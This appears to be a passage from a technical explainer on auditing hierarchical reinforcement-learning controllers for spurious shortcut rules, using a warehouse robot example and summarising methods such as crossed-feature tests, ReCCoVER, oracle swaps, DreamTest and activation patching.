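The log also contains no cases where the lamp is red and the bay is empty. The controller could therefore be following a different rule, which chooses CUT only if the lamp is green *and* the bay is empty. This rule makes the same choices as the camera rule in every situation that occurs in training, so no amount of ordinary data can distinguish the two. If someone later repaired the lamp or changed its schedule, a robot following this rule would start waiting at empty bays.

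### Crossing the lamp with the bay

To test whether the lamp influences the choice, the engineer changes its colour while keeping the bay the same. Two lamp colours and two states of the bay give four combinations.

| Lamp and bay | Share of ordinary decisions | Camera rule | Lamp rule | Green-and-empty rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green, empty | 49% | CUT | CUT | CUT |
| Green, occupied | 1% | WAIT | CUT | WAIT |
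| Red, empty | 0% | CUT | WAIT | WAIT |
| Red, occupied | 50% | WAIT | WAIT | WAIT |

Five trials in each of the four cells make 20 trials. If the controller follows the lamp rule, it picks CUT in all five trials with a green lamp and an occupied bay. A controller that followed the camera and made a mistake in 10% of trials would do this only once in 100,000 tests. In ordinary operation, the engineer would need about 500 decisions to see this combination of lamp and bay five times. The four-cell test needs fewer trials because half of them fall in cells where the camera rule and the lamp rule disagree.

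The measure that Zhao and colleagues used to reject false links between subgoals can quantify this advantage. Here it is I(choice; lamp | bay), which is how much the lamp helps predict the choice once the state of the bay is known. For a controller with the lamp rule, it is about 0.07 bits in the ordinary log and 1 bit in the four-cell test. For one with the green-and-empty rule, it is exactly 0 in the ordinary log, as if the lamp had no influence, and 0.5 bits in the test.

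*Towards Causal Model-Based Policy Optimization* (2025) applies the same reasoning to a light that turns on when a door is open. The light predicts the reward, but it adds no information about the reward once you know whether the door is open.

In a two-level system that uses call-and-return, the engineer has to set the lamp and the bay before the current sub-policy stops, because changing the lamp while WAIT is running may affect nothing until the next decision. The engineer needs to record only the choice, so the robot can be stopped as soon as it selects CUT, before it drives through the bay. The trials within a cell should vary in other respects, such as the time of day and the type of lorry, because five repetitions of an identical scene provide little more evidence than one.

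### Changes that should not make the task harder

Crossing features is harder in a complex task, where a change may also affect the task's difficulty. An agent that fails after such a change may have relied on the wrong feature, or it may face a harder problem. Blüml and colleagues dealt with this in their Atari tests by mostly choosing changes that make a game easier. In Freeway, for example, where a chicken has to cross a busy road, they stopped all the cars. They made such changes by overwriting values in the game's memory, which let them alter one part of the game without changing the rest.

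They also checked the assumption that these versions were easier. About 130 people practised one of 15 games, played it for 15 minutes, and then played a changed version. Their scores rose in 13 of the games, fell slightly in Bank Heist and fell more clearly in Ms. Pac-Man, where the change was a new maze. IMPALA, the deep learning method that was least affected by the changes, lost more than half its performance in 10 of the 15 games. All the agents tested were single policies.

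A lower score after a simplification is good evidence that the agent depended on something it should not have needed, but it does not identify the rule the agent learned. Stopped cars are also unfamiliar, which might disrupt a network for reasons unrelated to any shortcut. An audit of a controller can be more specific because it records which sub-policy the controller picks. A red lamp beside an empty bay is a suitable simplification for the robot, since CUT is safe there. If the robot waits, the difficulty of the task cannot explain its choice.

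### ReCCoVER

Someone must suspect the lamp before they can run the four-cell test. In *ReCCoVER*, Gajcin and Dusparic (2022) partly automated the search for features that mislead an agent, using a four-step algorithm they built for single policies.

To save time, ReCCoVER checks the policy only in critical states, which are states with a higher estimated value than any state the agent can reach with its next action. In these states, the agent is usually about to complete a subtask, so a wrong action does a lot of harm.

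The algorithm trains one network to learn a separate policy for each chosen subset of features. In each training episode, it picks one of these subsets at random, hides the other features and updates only the policy for that subset.

**It creates alternative environments.** Starting from a critical state, ReCCoVER sets one feature to a different value, which breaks any correlation between that feature and its causes. It keeps the altered state s only if the state is novel enough:

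novelty(s) = 1 / √n(s)

Here n(s) is the number of times the state occurred in a record of the agent's behaviour, and a state that never occurred has a novelty of 1. The experiments used a threshold of 0.9. A state that occurred twice has a novelty of 1/√2, or about 0.71, so only states that the agent had visited at most once qualified.

**It compares returns.** ReCCoVER runs the original policy π and each restricted policy π_G for k steps in every alternative environment. It detects *causal confusion*, meaning harmful reliance on an unintended correlation, if for some subset of features G

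R(π) ≪ R(π_G)

where R is the return over those k steps and ≪ means "much smaller than". This comparison guards against a false alarm. If the altered feature made the task impossible, for instance by moving the goal out of reach, the restricted policies would fail as well, and ReCCoVER would not flag the state.

Gajcin and Dusparic tested ReCCoVER on faults they had planted. In a 5 × 5 grid, a taxi had to pick up a passenger and drive to one of four destinations. They added a description of the passenger that normally indicated the destination, then scrambled the real destination during training so that the policy had to rely on the description. ReCCoVER found 16 critical states and created an average of 8.81 alternative environments for each. It flagged four states, one per destination, in which the taxi was about to drop off its passenger, but none of the pick-up states, where the destination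 does not yet matter.

In the other experiment, a car waited behind another vehicle at a traffic light. The planted policy ignored the light and copied the vehicle in front. ReCCoVER found two critical states and flagged the one at the light, because the policy ran a red light if the vehicle in front did. A restricted policy with no information about what the other vehicle was doing stopped correctly, but it would be unsuitable for the whole journey because the car needs that information elsewhere to avoid a collision.

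One simple remedy is to hide suspect features from the policy. *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2025) demonstrates this on a pole-balancing task by giving the policy the four relevant features and withholding eight misleading ones. The designer must know in advance which features are relevant, and that list must be correct in every state.

After each test, Gajcin and Dusparic trained a new policy to use the suggested features in the problem states, and ReCCoVER no longer flagged anything. But in the traffic task, they also trained the new policy with a lead vehicle that sometimes ran red lights. The improvement may have come from this wider range of training situations as much as from the choice of features.

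The experiments show that ReCCoVER can find a fault whose location is already known, in worlds with five or six features. Even with so few features, the researchers chose by hand which feature subsets to train on, using four of 32 possible subsets in the taxi task and three of 64 in the traffic task. With 20 features, there would be more than a million subsets. The researchers also manually examined the flagged environments to work out where the fault applied. They describe the work as exploratory.

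The algorithm could be adapted to a controller, although these experiments did not test this. Sub-policies would replace actions, and k would count the controller's choices. The engineer would hide features only from the controller, because a frozen CUT might crash without an input it needs. In the robot example, a controller that cannot see the lamp meets an occupied bay in 51% of its decisions, so it soon learns to use the camera. With a green lamp and an occupied bay, it would wait and earn 4, while the original controller would cut and earn −12, a gap large enough that ReCCoVER should flag it.

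With a red lamp and an empty bay, the same two controllers would earn 8 and 4. The algorithm might miss this smaller gap, because Gajcin and Dusparic assume that failure brings a large negative reward. It would also miss any harm that the reward leaves out. To detect a blocked fire door, the engineer would have to compare how often each controller blocks the door instead of comparing their returns.

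### Replacing the controller with an ideal one

When a two-level system performs badly, the engineer has to find out which level is responsible. In an *oracle swap*, the engineer keeps the sub-policies fixed and replaces the learned controller with one known to choose well. If performance recovers, the sub-policies were capable of the task and the learned controller was at fault.

In *Option-aware Temporally Abstracted Value for Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, Ahn, Choi and colleagues (2025) tested the controller of HIQL, a two-level method that learns from recorded data. The controller chooses subgoals and the lower level moves towards them. On many of eight difficult maze tasks, HIQL succeeded less than 20% of the time. They then replaced the controller with an oracle that knew the maze and always gave the centre of the next cell on the shortest path. With the same lower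 level, success rose to around 90%.

Ahn and colleagues traced the fault further, to the value estimates used to train the controller. HIQL favours a subgoal according to its *advantage*, the estimated value of the subgoal minus that of the current state. A subgoal closer to the final goal than the current state should have a positive advantage. They recorded near-optimal routes of 250 to 2,000 steps and compared HIQL's estimates along them with the correct values. The estimates matched well near the goal, but further away they often fell where they should have risen, so good subgoals received a negative advantage.

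Discounting makes such errors likely over long distances. In these tasks, each step before the goal gives a reward of −1. With γ = 0.99, moving from 50 steps away to 25 raises the correct value by about 17, but moving from 500 steps away to 475 raises it by only 0.19. A small estimation error can therefore reverse the sign of the estimated change. To address this, Ahn and colleagues update the value over several recorded steps at a time, which shortens the effective distance. Controllers trained this way performed well on the long tasks.

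The swap shows that the failure came from the controller, but not that the controller had learned an unintended rule. HIQL's controller had poor estimates and failed at its task, so the problem was poor performance. A controller that had learned the lamp rule would perform well in ordinary conditions, and swapping it out there would barely change the return. The oracle also always chose nearby subgoals, which may have made the lower level's job easier than any controller with longer-range subgoals could.

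Some failures can remain after an oracle swap, so the lower level may also be partly at fault. In *Mind the Gap*, Caselli, Massafra and colleagues (2026) added an upper-level planner to a frozen system for planning robot movements. The planner searches for subgoals with a learned model, unlike a controller trained by reward. On a simulated pushing task of medium length, the system succeeded 38.7% of the time with the planner's subgoals and 73.3% with true future states from the recordings as subgoals. The planner's subgoals therefore accounted for many of the failures, but more than a quarter of attempts failed even with good subgoals.

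Caselli and colleagues then measured how far each predicted subgoal was from the state reached at that point in the recording. Each plan had two subgoals, and the lower level received only the first before the system planned again.

| Plan | Error at first subgoal | Error at second subgoal |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded behaviour | 0.081 | 0.216 |
| Chosen by the planner's search | 0.347 | 0.011 |

The search had found plans that seemed to end almost exactly at the goal but passed through a poor intermediate state. An audit that checked only each plan's predicted end would have rated them highly. When the researchers restricted the search to behaviour close to the recordings and had the robot follow each plan to its end, success rose to 64.0%, compared with 52.7% for the original system without an upper level.

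### When a sub-policy's name is wrong

A choice can look correct in the log even though the sub-policy no longer does what its name suggests. Hu, Shridhar and colleagues (2026), in *What Matters in Orchestrating Robot Policies*, give an example in which a vision-language model, which processes images and text, sends written commands to a robot's lower-level policy. This upper level was not trained by reinforcement learning, so the results are more about how to test a hierarchy than about what a controller learns.

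In one test, after further training on a single instruction, the lower-level policy became less responsive to other commands, and the whole system's success rate fell from 73.3% to 32.0%. The upper level had not changed, so someone who read only its commands might have found them sensible and been unable to explain the failures.

The engineer should run each sub-policy alone from a range of logged start states and record what it does. If the sub-policy named CUT turns out to stop whenever it detects a lorry, choosing it at an occupied bay is much less dangerous than the name implies. The names may also need revision after every update to the lower level.

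Hu and colleagues also compared designs by changing one component at a time, with 200 trials on each of five tasks per category. Changing the lower-level policy made a large difference, but changing the size of the upper-level model made little. They also did the reverse of an oracle swap by building a scripted lower level that performs almost perfectly when given the right short commands. Any remaining failures therefore come mainly from the commands.

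### Testing pairs and sequences

Some faults appear only when one sub-policy runs after another. An engineer can find them by starting the second sub-policy from states in which the first one actually ended. Designers usually test a sub-policy from tidy starting positions, but the controller starts it wherever the previous one stopped. This test would reveal the fire-door fault.

There are usually too many longer sequences to test them all, so the engineer can begin with those that appear most often in the trained controller's log. For each one, the engineer compares the measured success rate with the rate expected from the individual tests. If three sub-policies each succeed 90% of the time and do not affect one another, all three should succeed in about 73% of runs. A measured rate of 50% would suggest that one of them makes the next start from a bad state. The engineer can then omit, replace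 or reorder one choice at a time, much as COLLATOR alters one field of a plan.

Tests on short tasks can hide large differences between systems. Hu and colleagues compared a robot policy without an upper level, a simple hierarchy, and their best hierarchy on tasks of different lengths.

| System | Short tasks | Long tasks |
|---|---|---|
| No upper level | 69.6% | 25.3% |
| Simple hierarchy | 69.6% | 40.6% |
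| Best hierarchy | 78.2% | 67.1% |

On short tasks, the simple hierarchy did no better than the policy without an upper level. The quality of the upper level became clear only when the robot had to combine several skills. But the success rate on a long task doesn't measure the side effects of the sequence, so these tests also need the separate task measures.

### Searching for failing cases

Testing at random wastes most runs if failures are rare. Recent methods use the agent's training history or knowledge of the task to pick more promising tests. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *DreamTest*, train a world model, a network that predicts how an episode will unfold, on the step-by-step log of an agent's training. Given a new test, such as a parking layout, the model imagines K episodes, including the agent's actions. The score of test c is

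s(c) = (1/K) Σₖ Σₜ P(episode k ends at step t) × P(failure if it ends there)

Suppose an imagined episode has a 20% chance of ending at step 1, with a predicted failure probability of 0.1, and an 80% chance of ending at step 2, with a predicted failure probability of 0.9. Its score is 0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.74. A search algorithm looks for tests with high scores, and the simulator runs only the tests the algorithm selects.

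Xu and colleagues gave each method 50 simulator runs per task and counted the failures not already in the training log. The figures below are averages over ten repetitions for the best combination of predictor and search algorithm.

| Task | DreamTest | Best earlier predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Parking a car | 14.5 | 11.2 |
| Keeping a humanoid upright | 21.5 | 17.6 |
| Driving from camera images | 12.2 | 6.8 |

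Random tests found only 0.5 new failures on the parking task. The difference between DreamTest and the best earlier predictor was statistically significant for parking and driving, but not for the humanoid. DreamTest also found more varied failures. The researchers grouped failures by how the agent moved, and DreamTest's failures covered the most groups, almost regardless of how fine the groups were.

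The researchers also found two errors in earlier evaluations that could mislead an audit. First, training logs contain outcomes from earlier versions of the agent, so some are out of date. When the researchers repeated 4,547 parking tests with the final agent, 71 recorded failures passed and 20 recorded successes failed, which lowered the failure rate from 2.6% to 1.4%. Second, searches that start from known failures often find the same ones again, which inflates the count unless the tester excludes repeats.

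*Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2026) presents a method that instead uses people's knowledge of which situations make a task difficult. It required less than half the effort of random testing. For the robot, this might mean concentrating tests on busy hours and badly lit bays.

Both methods test single policies and search for outright failures. A controller that waits at an empty bay because the lamp is red causes only a delay, so they could miss it. An engineer could adapt the search by scoring each test on whether the controller's choice departs from the written rule. DreamTest's world model would still be unreliable for a red lamp with an empty bay, because it learns to predict the agent's actions from a log that contains no such case. The engineer has to run the real controller to test that case.

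### Looking inside the controller

The map that misled reviewers of the Pong agent studied by Dillies and colleagues was a saliency map, a popular kind of explanation. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) reviewed how researchers used saliency maps and found that the explanations were often subjective and impossible to disprove. They restated such explanations as testable claims, changed the game to see whether the claims held, and concluded that the maps are better for exploring than explaining. For the robot, a map that highlights the lamp would be a good reason to run the four-cell test, but not a substitute for it.

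Engineers can also examine the network's internal activations. Caselli and colleagues trained a decoder that turns their planner's numerical subgoals back into pictures. The ideal subgoals produced pictures of recognisable arrangements of objects, while the planner's own subgoals produced blurred pictures that often did not match anything the robot could reach. The pictures became sharper after the researchers restricted the search. Decoding makes a subgoal much easier to inspect, but it does not explain why the planner chose it. The decoder can also introduce errors, particularly for subgoals unlike those it trained on.

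A linear probe, such as the one Kobayashi and colleagues used to read an agent's destination, might recover the lamp's colour from the activations of a controller that never uses it, because the colour is part of the input. To test whether the controller uses the colour, the engineer can replace the part of the activations that represents green with the corresponding part from a scene with a red lamp. If the choice changes from CUT to WAIT while everything else stays the same, the lamp's colour influenced the choice. Kobayashi and colleagues also changed activations, but they did so to redirect an agent rather than to audit it.

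### Unlisted features and impossible states

An experiment can test only the features that someone thought to vary. If every lorry in the four-cell test has its headlights on, a controller that relies on headlights will appear to follow the camera rule, but it will drive into a parked lorry whose headlights are off.

Variation within a cell can reveal such a feature. Suppose the lamp is green and the bay is occupied in ten trials, and a controller that should not choose at random picks CUT in four of them. Something else must be affecting the choice, and the engineer can look for what those four trials have in common. This works only if the unlisted feature varies between trials, which is more likely if they use different lorries, drivers and times of day, even if nobody yet suspects that these matter.

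Changing one feature can also create a state that could never exist. If an engineer edits the lorry out of the camera image while a floor sensor still registers its weight, the controller receives contradictory information. Its choice may then be poor evidence of what it would do at a bay that was actually empty. Where possible, the engineer should move the lorry itself so that every sensor registers the change.

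Some combinations can occur only when equipment fails. For example, if a sensor in the bay controls the lamp directly, the lamp can be green while the bay is occupied only if the sensor or its wiring fails. The engineer should still test this combination, because a controller with the lamp rule would drive into the occupied bay when that fault occurs.
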